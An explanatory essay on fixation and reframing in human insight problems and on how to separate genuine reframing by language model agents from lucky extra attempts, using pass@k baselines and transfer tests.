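# Testing whether language model agents can reframe a problem when they are stuck

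## What do fixation, impasse and reframing mean for people and for language model agents?

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker published the candle problem, a classic test of problem solving, in 1935. The participant receives a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn without dripping wax on the table below. Many people try to tack the candle directly to the wall, and others try to glue it on with melted wax. Neither method works. The solution is to tip out the tacks, pin the empty box to the wall and stand the candle in it. Most adults would agree that a box can hold something up, but because this box comes full of tacks, they see it as a container and don't think of using it as a shelf.

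Psychologists have used such puzzles ever since to study how people get stuck and how they get unstuck. A similar question now arises for language model agents, programs in which a language model acts on a computer, receives the result and acts again. An agent can work on one problem for hours and make dozens of failed attempts. If it then succeeds, it may have changed its approach, or another attempt with the old approach may have worked.

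### What holds people back in the candle problem

Duncker called the obstacle functional fixedness, meaning that a person who has just seen an object used in its usual way is slow to use it in another. The evidence is that people do better on the task when the tacks lie beside an empty box than when the tacks are in it, although the objects and the goal are the same.

The effect seems to depend on knowing what boxes are for. In a similar task reported in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000), six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use a box as a support if they had first seen it used as a container. Five-year-olds showed no such difference, and they did better than the older children after seeing the box used as a container.

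*Dissipation of Functional Fixedness by Means of Conceptual Grouping Tasks* (Terborg, 1968) recounts criticisms that Duncker's experiments had few participants, did not test for statistical significance, and compared groups that differed in more than the use of the object they had seen. But in 1952 the psychologist Adamson repeated three of Duncker's five problems, including the box problem, with more participants and tighter controls, and got the same result.

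Extra motivation does not remove the obstacle. In 1962, Sam Glucksberg offered some participants cash for a fast solution, and when the boxes were full, they did worse than participants who were offered none. Underlining the materials in the text did help in a written version at Stanford University, where it raised the share of solvers from 25% to 50%. Glucksberg also asked people to recall the objects in front of them. According to Terborg's summary, solvers tended to list a "box", while people who failed often listed "a box of tacks". Those who failed apparently did not see the box as a separate object they could use.

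A *frame* is a solver's representation of a problem's elements, permitted moves, constraints and goal. In the usual frame of the candle problem, the box of tacks is a single element whose only use is to supply tacks. *Fixation* means staying with a failing or inferior approach because an earlier influence makes it dominant. In functional fixedness, which is one type of fixation, that influence is an object's normal use. A solver is at an *impasse* when it has no promising next step or keeps taking steps that fail. *Reframing*, which psychologists also call restructuring, means replacing the frame rather than making another attempt within it.

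Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, describe how these states follow one another. Past experience shapes a person's first representation of a problem, which brings certain knowledge to mind, and that knowledge defines a space of possible solutions. If the space contains no solution, the person gets stuck. One way out is to drop a constraint. People normally want to open a door without damaging it, so someone facing a locked door looks for a key. In an emergency, they drop that constraint and look for an axe. Knoblich and colleagues describe this change as one of the mind's responses to persistent failure rather than a deliberate step, so in their account the earlier failures help cause the new frame.

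According to the review *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, impasse is common before an insight but not necessary, and people can also solve any so-called insight problem analytically. Someone could solve the candle problem by listing every object on the table and trying each in every role. So a correct answer does not show that the solver reframed anything, and a tester has to look at the steps that led to it.

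### Search within a frame and search for a new one

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon proposed in 1990 that insight is a kind of search. Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995), in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*, set out the proposal formally before criticizing it. A problem space consists of a set of operations *O* that turn one state into another, a set of goal states *G*, and a set of initial states *I*. In ordinary problem solving, the solver searches the states that *O* can reach from *I*, using rules of thumb to pick the next move. Kaplan and Simon added a higher space in which every point is a problem space. The solver picks one, searches inside it, and returns to the higher space to look for another if no operation seems to make progress.

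In these terms, trying to attach the candle with tacks and then with wax is search inside one problem space. That space does not include the operation "pin the box to the wall", so further search cannot reach the goal until reframing adds that operation.

Kaplan and Simon's own example was the mutilated checkerboard, an 8-by-8 board with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. There are an enormous number of arrangements to try, and all of them fail. It is quicker to look at the colours. Each domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists. A person who reasons this way has changed the goal as well as the moves, from finding an arrangement to proving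 that there is none. Kaplan and Simon found that people who solved the problem quickly noticed such unchanging features sooner.

Wolf and colleagues object that the theory is unfalsifiable. Whatever a person does, a researcher can describe it afterwards as a move in the higher space, adding a new representation or rule of thumb if needed to fit the data. Even a theory that denies any change of representation can be described as a higher space with a single point. They would keep the experimental findings, including the one about noticing unchanging features, and discard the framework.

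This seems right as a criticism of the theory's power to explain. The distinction between two levels of search still works as a description, but the objection also applies to anyone who wants to use the distinction in a test. Allen Newell and Simon had themselves suggested in 1976 that problem solving takes place in one large space that includes all the representations. In that space, using the box as a shelf is just another move, and nobody ever reframes. A tester who decides which moves belong to the old frame after seeing the result can therefore count any success as a new frame, or none. To prevent this, the tester must write down before the test begins which moves belong to the old frame and which would show a new one.

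### How a language model agent produces an attempt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *sampling*, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because each token is picked at random, two runs from the same starting text can diverge early and end in different answers.

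A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance matters. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z_i*, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the top token rises to 87% and the last one falls below 2%. At 2 the three are much closer together, at 51%, 31% and 19%. At a temperature of zero the program simply takes the top token every time.

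Raising the temperature makes unlikely continuations more frequent, whether they are inventive or garbled. If a model finds the shelf more often at a high temperature, it is most likely because rare openings come up more often. The temperature formula has no term for past failures.

In a standard agent, the model's weights (the numbers set in the network by training) stay the same throughout a task, so a failed attempt can affect the next output only through the *context*. The context is all the text the model is given at a step, which can include its own earlier attempts. Its length is limited, and long-running agents often cut or summarise the older parts, so a failed attempt may be lost. Some agents also save notes to files, but a note has no effect until the agent reads it back into the context.

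Many current models write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. The model samples the trace token by token, like the rest of its output, and the trace becomes part of the context for what follows. A sentence in the trace such as "this isn't working, let me think about it differently" can therefore influence later steps, but writing it does not mean the model has changed its approach.

An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model the task and a list of available actions, such as running a command or editing a file. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the action and its result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This continues until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out. After nineteen failures, the context may therefore hold all nineteen failed actions and their error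 messages, which all affect the probabilities of the next action.

### Nineteen failures and a success

An agent trying to make a failing software test pass might rewrite the same function nineteen times without success, then get the test to pass on the twentieth attempt.

The twentieth attempt may have been another rewrite of the function, no better informed than the others, that happened to be right. An agent with even a small chance of success at each attempt will eventually succeed. Or the agent may have stopped rewriting the function, opened the data file that the test loads, and corrected a bad entry there. That would be a change of frame, because the agent now places the fault in the data and treats editing the data as a permitted move. The benchmark records one solved task in both cases, so the score doesn't show which happened.

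A third possibility, between these two, is that the error messages may have narrowed down what was wrong with the function, so that the twentieth rewrite was much better than the first while the frame stayed the same. Robert Weisberg and Jerry Suls found in 1973 that people also use what they learn from failed attempts at insight problems in later attempts. For example, someone who has watched a candle fall off the wall knows how heavy it is and looks for a stronger support. Using feedback well is valuable, but it is not reframing, and a test that compares reframing only with blind luck would not distinguish the two.

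The difference between reframing and repetition matters most for problems that the old frame cannot solve. A larger budget helps an agent that relies on repetition succeed more often only if each attempt has some chance of working, which is not the case when using just tacks and wax in the candle problem.

### Where the comparison with people is weak

A tester can, in effect, make a language model forget a failed attempt by deleting the context and starting again from the same opening text. Repeating this as often as needed shows directly how often fresh attempts succeed. No human experiment has an exact equivalent, because a person who has failed at the candle problem cannot go back to never having seen it. For a model, "the twentieth attempt" can therefore mean either the twentieth step of one continuous run or the last of twenty separate runs. Separate runs pass nothing on to each other,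 so if the twentieth run begins in a better frame, the nineteen earlier failures did not contribute to it.

People can also be new to a puzzle, which models mostly cannot. Terborg used only students who had not yet heard of functional fixedness. The candle problem and its solution have been in print for decades and are widely available online, so a model that suggests using the box as a shelf may just be repeating a familiar answer.

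Impasse is even harder to apply to agents. Knoblich and colleagues define it by a feeling of not knowing what to do, together with a halt in visible activity. An agent has no known counterpart of the feeling, and it normally doesn't halt, because the loop keeps prompting the model for another action and the model keeps producing one. A model can write "I am stuck", but it samples those words like any others. A tester can therefore observe only the repetition of steps that fail. Reframing in an agent likewise refers only to behaviour, meaning that the agent's actions stop fitting the old frame and begin to fit a new one. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles a person's moment of insight.

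Suddenness, a traditional sign of insight, is also of little use here. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*

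## How do psychologists bring on fixation and recognise a reframing?

The candle problem relies on what people already know about boxes. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a method that produces fixation during the experiment. Participants solve several problems the same way, then receive one that has a simpler solution, or one that the practised method can't solve. Luchins called the result *Einstellung*, usually known in English as *mental set*, which means fixation on a method because it solved earlier problems.

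### Luchins's water jars

Each problem gives the sizes of three jars, A, B and C, and a target amount of water to measure out. The jars have no markings, so the participant can only fill them, empty them and pour from one to another. In one training problem, A holds 21 units, B holds 127, C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves every training problem.

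A *critical problem* follows, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The formula still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling A and pouring off C is much easier, since 23 − 3 = 20. An *extinction problem* comes later, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. B − A − 2C now leaves 42 units, and only A − C gives the right amount.

In one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method (Shulman, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, 1951). People without the training almost always took the short route (Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, *Investigating the effect of Mental Set on Insight Problem Solving*, 2008). The anonymous teaching page *When Familiar Solutions Block Better Ones* gives Luchins's failure rates on the extinction problem as 64% with training and 5% without. Some trained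 participants gave up and called the problem impossible, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. They had reached an impasse even though the problem needed only a subtraction that most adults can do in their heads.

Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 training problems to test Luchins's belief that any beyond the first made no difference. The table shows what percentage of each group used the short method on both critical problems, before and after the extinction problem, and what percentage solved the extinction problem.

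| Training problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method, before | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Short method, after | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |
| Solved extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |

One training problem was enough to stop most people from using the short method, but many failed the extinction problem only after 20 or more. The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough, though the overall decline is clear. Everyone who had solved five or ten training problems passed the extinction problem, which is hard to reconcile with the 64% who failed it in Luchins's data after about as many. Time pressure may explain some of the difference. Shulman reports that people under time pressure stuck more to the long method, and when Luchins told a class of schoolchildren that speed would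 count towards their grades, only three of 98 solved the extinction problem.

Shulman pointed out that someone who has practised the long method can apply it to a critical problem in a few seconds, while looking for a shortcut might take longer. Staying with the method is then a reasonable choice. The method fails on the extinction problem, so persisting with it there is better evidence of fixation.

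Some of the difficulty seems to come from where people look. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises studies in which participants searched for another solution to a water jar problem but kept starting with the wrong jar. Eye-tracking showed that people who never found the short method kept their attention on the jars used in the long one.

A mental set can come from using an object as well as from repeating a formula. Öllinger and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Birch and Rabinowitz had people complete electrical circuits, one group using a switch each time and the other a relay. Everyone then had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Each group tended to choose as the weight the object it had not used in the circuits, while a control group had no preference. Because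 the two groups preferred different objects, the result can't be due to one object making a better weight.

### Matchstick arithmetic

A person who finds A − C has dropped a habit but is still adding and subtracting the same jars, so it is debatable whether this counts as a new frame. Knoblich and colleagues used a puzzle that cannot be solved within the usual frame. The participant sees a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and must correct it by moving one stick.

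Moving the stick in IV from before the V to after it corrects IV = III + III to VI = III + III. This is easy because people expect to change the numbers in a wrong sum. IX = VI − III is harder. The solution is to move one stick from the equals sign to the minus sign, which swaps the two signs and gives IX − VI = III. Most people don't consider changing the signs at first, because they are used to the signs being fixed in school arithmetic. Dropping an assumption like this is called *constraint relaxation*.

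The way people group the sticks can also make a problem hard. In XI = III + III, the solution is to shift one of the slanted sticks of the X to make a V, which again gives VI = III + III. People read X as a single symbol and have trouble seeing the sticks in it. Breaking such a familiar unit into parts is called *chunk decomposition*. An X is a "tight" chunk because its parts mean nothing separately, while IV is a "loose" one because I and V are themselves numerals.

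These problems all take one move, so a longer search can't explain why some are harder. Eye movements also fit the explanation. In a 2001 study that Öllinger and colleagues summarise, people working on problems that required changing a sign looked mostly at the numbers before they got stuck. After the impasse, those who went on to solve the problem looked at the signs for longer than those who failed. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the final answer, and the researchers could say in advance which part of the equation mattered.

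Öllinger and colleagues then combined the matchsticks with Luchins's training. In one experiment, participants solved 27 ordinary problems that only required changing a number, mixed with problems that required constraint relaxation or chunk decomposition. The training had no detectable effect on these harder problems. In another experiment, all the training problems required breaking up an X or a V. Participants then tried VI = VI + VI, which is solved by turning the plus sign into an equals sign (VI = VI = VI). Only 2 of 36 people solved it, compared with 9 of 36 in a control group that had worked on anagrams. So a frame that people first reached through insight can cause fixation a few minutes later.

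### Theories of how people get stuck and unstuck

According to *representational change theory*, people reach an impasse because their first representation of a problem excludes the solution. Stellan Ohlsson developed the theory, and Knoblich and colleagues tested it with matchstick problems. If it is right, a problem's difficulty should depend on which constraint or chunk blocks the solution, and practice at removing one should help mainly on problems blocked by the same one.

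James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a different account in 2001, *progress monitoring theory*. Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which a person must connect nine dots in a three-by-three square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Solving it requires drawing beyond the edge of the square. One solution is to draw along the top row and past its last dot, come back diagonally through the middle dots of the right column and bottom row, go up the left column, and finish diagonally through the centre.

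MacGregor and colleagues suggest that people judge each line by whether it makes enough progress to cover all the dots with the lines allowed, and look for another kind of move only when it doesn't. A simple standard is that each line should cover at least the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. With nine dots and four lines, the first line needs to cover 2.25 dots, and a line along the top row covers three. Six dots and three lines remain, so the next line needs to cover two, and a line down the right side does. Four dots and two lines remain, and a line along the bottom covers another two. The last line must then cover two dots, but from that corner it can reach only one without leaving the square. A person who plans one line at a time therefore meets the standard until the last line and has little reason to try anything else.

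Progress monitoring theory predicts that people will look for new kinds of move sooner if they can plan further ahead, or if the puzzle shows them earlier that their moves are falling short. Representational change theory attributes more of the nine-dot problem's difficulty to the assumption that lines must stay inside the square. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that they had to draw outside the square, and most still failed. That result counts against this assumption being the only obstacle, and Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson have since argued that the problem has several sources of difficulty at once. The two theories are partly compatible, since progress monitoring mainly explains when people give up on an approach and representational change explains what has to change when they do.

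Weisberg and others hold that insight is ordinary search and needs no special process. Öllinger and colleagues describe one version of this view, in which a solver always uses the strongest procedure that fits the situation. Success strengthens a procedure and failure weakens it. Suppose the usual procedure has a strength of 16, an unusual one has a strength of 1, and each failure halves a procedure's strength. After five failures the usual procedure's strength is 0.5, and the solver switches. An observer sees five repetitions and then an abrupt change of approach, although the strength fell gradually and the solver knew both procedures from the start.

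Training on ordinary problems did not make the matchstick insight problems harder, although it should have if only a procedure's strength mattered. Öllinger and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas in a model where a change of representation makes a new procedure available, and repeated success then strengthens that procedure until it blocks others. A null result is weaker support than a positive one, but this one is more convincing because training did interfere in the second experiment.

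The three theories suggest different experiments. Representational change theory suggests changing the hidden constraint while keeping the number of moves the same. Progress monitoring suggests changing how soon failure becomes visible, and the search view suggests counting the failures before a switch in approach. An abrupt switch alone doesn't favour any of the three.

### Ratings of closeness, feelings of insight and hints

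In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people working on problems to rate every 15 seconds how "warm" they felt, meaning how close they thought they were to a solution. On algebra problems the ratings tended to climb steadily. On insight problems they stayed low until shortly before the answer. This pattern fits a sudden change of frame, but it would also appear if people made gradual progress that they couldn't report. Metcalfe had found in 1986 that a gradual rise in warmth on insight problems tended to come before a wrong answer.

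The "Aha!" feeling of sudden understanding is not a dependable sign either, because people can apparently have it and still give a wrong answer. People who report the feeling on verbal puzzles are more often right. But in a study of matchstick arithmetic, Wiley and Ohlsson found no such relationship when participants worked without hints. With hints, the relationship appeared only on problems whose solutions the hint did not directly give away.

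Hints reveal more about the obstacle, because the experimenter chooses what they contain. If people fail a matchstick problem but succeed once they learn that the signs can change, they were probably held back by assuming the signs were fixed. A general warning is less informative. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers, and over half of them then used the simplest method on the remaining problems. But in a 1950 paper quoted by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and Luchins judged that attempts to prevent or weaken the set had mostly been ineffective. According to Shulman, the set remained strong even when they used real jars and liquid.

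### Breaks and new surroundings

People sometimes solve a problem after leaving it alone, an effect called *incubation*. One explanation is that they forget their wrong ideas. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, tested the more specific explanation that people associate wrong ideas with the surroundings in which they had them.

One study used word puzzles that ask for one word that goes with three others. For "luck", "belly" and "pie", the answer is "pot". Before the puzzles, 146 students memorised misleading words such as "fortune", "fat" and "chart", with each set of three printed over a photograph of a place. The students practised until the photograph brought the words to mind. They then had five seconds to solve each puzzle with the matching photograph behind it. They solved 42% of the puzzles, compared with 60% for people in an earlier study without misleading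 words. The comparison is rough because the earlier participants were a different group tested elsewhere.

Students then saw each puzzle again, either immediately or after about two minutes of other puzzles, with either the same photograph or a new one. They solved more of the puzzles they had initially missed when the retest was delayed, and more when the photograph was new. A new photograph made no reliable difference on an immediate retest, but it produced a small, reliable improvement after the delay, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A second experiment with 120 students gave nearly the same result. The claim that a new photograph helps *more* after a delay rests on the two experiments combined (p = 0.045), as neither showed it alone.

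The design separates several reasons for a late success. A retest gives everyone five more seconds, so students would solve some puzzles with the extra time alone. The immediate retest with the old photograph gives a rough estimate of how many. The delayed retests with old and new photographs allow equal time for forgetting, resting or unconscious work, so any difference between their results must come from the photograph. Even so, a student who thinks of "pot" once "fortune" and "chart" no longer come to mind has escaped a fixation without necessarily seeing the puzzle in a new way.

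### Thinking aloud, before and after a first success

In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) looked for signs of a new frame in what people said and what they did next. They recruited 202 people online and kept 189 after exclusions. Participants thought aloud while working on five matchstick equations, with up to four minutes for each. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was right and could try again, but never saw the solution to a problem they had failed.

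The equations came in five types, each solved by a different kind of change, such as altering a numeral or a sign. Each participant received five equations, all of one type in the Same group and one of each type in the Different group. Participants solved 47.5% of the problems overall, ranging from 81% for the easiest type to 19% for the hardest, which requires a statement like VI = VI = VI.

In the Same group, accuracy rose from 0.32 on the first problem to 0.75 on the fifth, according to the statistical model Nasvytis and Fan fitted to the answers. In the Different group, it stayed between 0.32 and 0.39. General practice with matchstick problems therefore helped little, and nearly all of the improvement depended on meeting the same hidden structure again. Among people who had solved at least one of the first four problems, the Same group solved 83.7% of the later ones and the Different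 group 44.0%. The Same group's correct answers were also faster, taking about 90 seconds compared with 179.

The second comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. People in the Same group who succeeded early were more likely to have been given an easy type of problem, and all their later problems were of that type too. In the Different group, an early success on an easy problem was followed by harder ones. If everyone could solve one type and nobody could solve another, anyone in the Same group who solved their first problem would solve all the rest without having learned anything. The rise from 0.32 to 0.75 doesn't have this weakness, because each person in the Same group faced one type throughout.

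When participants first solved a problem, they talked for a larger share of the time, by about six percentage points in the Same group and four in the Different group. A program that classified their remarks by meaning distinguished first-success trials from earlier failures with 64% accuracy in the Same group and 75% in the Different group, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also mentioned about two fewer candidate moves than on earlier problems. Nasvytis and Fan read this as a narrower search, but participants had more time to mention moves on the earlier problems, because all of those in the comparison were failures that ran the full four minutes.

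After the first success, only the Same group kept changing. Its members talked more and faster, considered even fewer moves, and began to name the type of problem or remark that it resembled an earlier one. These remarks were the clearest verbal sign of a reusable idea, but they rose only from 0.3% to 2.1% of what the group said, and they stayed near zero in the Different group. Much of the benefit of experience showed in the answers and hardly at all in the speech, since the program couldn't distinguish people who had met a type of problem before from those who hadn't by their words on the same problem.

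Nasvytis and Fan treat the first correct answer as their marker of a new frame and acknowledge that they didn't measure insight directly. The marker is weak because some of their problems required only moving a stick within a numeral, which people can do in the ordinary frame. People's speech at a first success may partly reflect being about to get the answer right, whether or not they have reframed the problem.

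### Why reuse is better evidence than one solution

A *transfer test* follows a person's first success with a new problem that has the same hidden structure, to help tell whether they learned something from the first problem or just guessed luckily. A lucky guess doesn't improve their chance on later problems. If that chance is 32% per problem, the chance of solving four more in a row is 0.32⁴, or about 1%. If learning from the first problem raised it to 75% per problem, the chance of solving all four would be about 32%. A run of further successes is therefore much easier to explain if the person learned something from the first.

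The calculation assumes that the person found that type of problem hard at first. Someone who could always solve it will also succeed every time, so the tester needs either a record of the person failing on that type earlier or a comparable group that is seeing it for the first time.

Reuse can also be mere repetition, as when Luchins's trained participants applied B − A − 2C to problem after problem without reframing anything. Öllinger and colleagues came close to separating repetition from reframing in their third experiment. One group practised a single way of changing the signs in a matchstick equation, and another practised several. Both groups then received a new problem that also required changing a sign. The group with varied practice did much better than a control group, while the group that had repeated one move did no better than the controls. Only the group with varied practice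 seems to have learned that signs in general can change.

Both groups also did worse than the controls on an ordinary problem that only required changing a number. This is also evidence of reframing, because a person who has taken up a new frame should do better on problems that fit it and, for a while, worse on problems that fit the old one. Luck would produce neither effect, and a general gain in skill or effort would not make people worse at the old kind of problem.

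### Which measures work for a language model

The water jar design needs little change to work with language models. A tester can put worked training problems in the context, vary their number, and give the same extinction problem to runs that have no training problems. The answer is a formula, so the tester can also see which method the model used. But the puzzle is famous, so new problems with the same logic are safer than Luchins's own. Crooks and McNeil excluded 16 of their original 107 participants for having heard of it.

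Hints are more useful for testing models than people, because a tester can run the same model from the same point with and without the hint, while psychologists have to compare different people.

Warmth ratings and Aha reports are not useful measures for language models. A model will give a number when asked how close it is to a solution, but there's no reason to assume that the number tracks its progress. A tester can instead stop a run at several points, continue it many times from each, and count how often the continuations succeed. Eye movements have no exact counterpart, though the files an agent opens and the parts of a program it edits are a usable record of where it is searching. A reasoning trace resembles think-aloud speech, but it feeds into the model's later output and may have been shaped by training.

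The incubation experiments apply only partly to language models. Waiting does not change a model whose weights and context stay the same. Removing the failed attempts from the context is closer to Smith and Beda's use of a new photograph, but it also removes anything the model could have learned from those attempts.

Transfer tests carry over best to language model agents, as long as the first success remains in the context or in notes the agent reads. The tester gives the new problem to two copies of the model, one with the success in its context and one with only the earlier failures. If the first copy does better, the difference comes from the text of that success. Problems that share the constraint but need a different move can show whether the model has picked up more than the original move.

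## How can reframing be told apart from a lucky extra attempt?

Before attributing a late success to reframing, a tester must know how often extra attempts alone would have succeeded. *Resampling* means drawing another answer from the same model on the same problem without using information from earlier failures. The *resampling baseline* is the success rate of such attempts given the same budget.

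### The success rate of fresh attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time it starts afresh. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and *k* in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds. Researchers call the probability of this *pass@k*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

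If the chance of success on each independent attempt, p, is 4%, the probability that twenty attempts all fail is 0.96^20, or about 44%, so pass@20 is about 56%. Solving the problem within twenty attempts is therefore unsurprising even if the agent never reframes it.

The formula requires p to be the same on every attempt. This seems to hold for separate runs of an unchanged model. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a small Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, using five batches of 256 answers for each problem. Each problem's success rate varied between batches barely more than it would by chance.

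The tester doesn't know p, and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The tester draws *n* fresh attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the number *c* that are correct. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

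Putting the observed success rate of 20% straight into the first formula gives 49%, but Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. For example, if p = 50% and there are two attempts, the true pass@2 is 75%. The chance of no successes is 25%, of one success 50%, and of two successes 25%. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%, while the estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%. In a test of reframing, the shortcut would set the baseline too low and make ordinary retries look better than they are.

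Even a good estimator needs many attempts on a hard problem. If the chance of success per attempt, p, is 12%, then pass@20 is 92%, but 24 fresh attempts will all fail about one time in twenty. So 24 failures are weak evidence that a later success beat the baseline. After 300 failures, it is hard to believe that p is much above 1%, so pass@20 is probably below about 18%.

The retry and the fresh attempts it is compared with must also have the same total budget. If a retry uses three times as much text as a fresh attempt, it should be compared with three fresh attempts.

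### Two frames and twenty attempts

The following example uses invented numbers. A problem has a wrong frame, in which no attempt can succeed, and a productive frame, in which each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. A fresh attempt uses the productive frame with probability 0.05. First-attempt accuracy is therefore 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Three solvers with this first-attempt accuracy get twenty attempts each.

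One solver picks a frame at the start and never changes it. In 95% of runs it picks the wrong frame and fails every attempt. In the other 5% it picks the productive frame and is almost certain to succeed, because all twenty attempts would have to fail, each with probability 0.2. It therefore solves the problem in about 5% of runs.

Another solver starts afresh on every attempt, with no memory of the last one. Its success rate is the resampling baseline of 56%.

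The last solver leaves the wrong frame with probability 0.15 after each failure there, and keeps the productive frame once it has it. Its success rate takes two steps to work out:

- It stays in the wrong frame for all twenty attempts with probability 0.95 × 0.85^19, or about 0.043. The exponent is 19 because a change after the twentieth failure comes too late.
- It can also change frame near the end and then fail its remaining attempts. The likeliest way is to change just before the last attempt and miss, which has probability 0.95 × 0.85^18 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.0015. Earlier changes bring the total to about 0.002.

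It therefore fails about 4.5% of the time and succeeds about 95% of the time.

| Solver | Moves to the productive frame after failing in the wrong one | Succeeds on attempt 1 | Succeeds on attempt 2, if attempt 1 failed | Succeeds within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes frame | 0% | 4% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Starts afresh | 5% | 4% | 4% | 56% |
| Leaves the wrong frame after failures | 15% | 4% | 13% | 95% |

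The second column gives working definitions. A solver shows *fixation* if, after a failure, it is less likely to adopt the productive frame than a fresh attempt is, and *reframing* if it is more likely. The fresh-attempt rate here is 5%, so the solver at 0% is fixated, the solver at 15% reframes, and the solver that starts afresh does neither.

These definitions describe tendencies over many runs. A solver that starts afresh will sometimes fail in the wrong frame and then succeed in the productive one, and a recording of that run could look just like insight. In the example, a single move to the productive frame is only three times as likely from the reframing solver as from the one that starts afresh.

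Retries with earlier failures in the context can do better or worse than the baseline of independent attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that they did worse than the same number of independent attempts, mainly because the models explored less. In *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), models were told when an answer was wrong and asked to try something else, and they needed substantially fewer attempts to reach a given success rate than with independent sampling.

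### Why averages give the wrong baseline

Suppose that half the problems in a test are impossible for a model, and that it solves each of the others with probability p = 8% per attempt. First-attempt accuracy is again 4%. Twenty fresh attempts solve 1 − 0.92^20, or 81%, of the possible problems and none of the impossible ones, or about 41% overall. Because every attempt is fresh, no failure can affect a later attempt. But a tester who puts the average of 4% into the formula expects 56%, and wrongly concludes from the shortfall that the model is fixated.

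The same mistake can hide real reframing. If retries solved 50% of these problems, they would exceed the correct baseline of 41% but fall below the incorrect one.

Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to an average success rate always overestimates the success rate of fresh attempts if the problems differ in difficulty. Extra attempts are mostly wasted on easy problems, which the model has usually solved already, so gains there can't make up for the hard ones. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Twenty fresh attempts would solve them with probabilities of nearly 100%, 98% and 10%, an average of 69%. Putting the average single-attempt probability of 36% into the formula gives more than 99.9%.

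Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, saw this pattern on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, that chance shrank much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved.

Data from a coding agent show how large the error can be. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used four separate runs of the agent OpenHands on each of 500 software tasks and calculated how many it would complete if it stopped at its first success. It completed 59.7% with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four, whereas the formula with the average success rate predicts 1 − 0.403^4, or about 97%, for four attempts. Among the tasks still unsolved before each attempt, the success rate was 60% on the first attempt, 16%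 on the second, 7% on the third and 5% on the fourth. The runs shared no memory, so this decline came from the tasks that were left, although someone watching might well think the agent was becoming more fixed on a failing approach.

Huang explains the decline with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the first attempt solves half of all tasks, and 90% of the remaining tasks are hard. The second attempt solves only 18% of those remaining tasks, although neither the agent nor the tasks have changed.

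This makes many statistics about agents hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives figures for SWE-agent, an older coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The lower rate is consistent with the failed edit leading the model astray, but equally with failed edits happening mostly in difficult files, where the next edit would also have been difficult.

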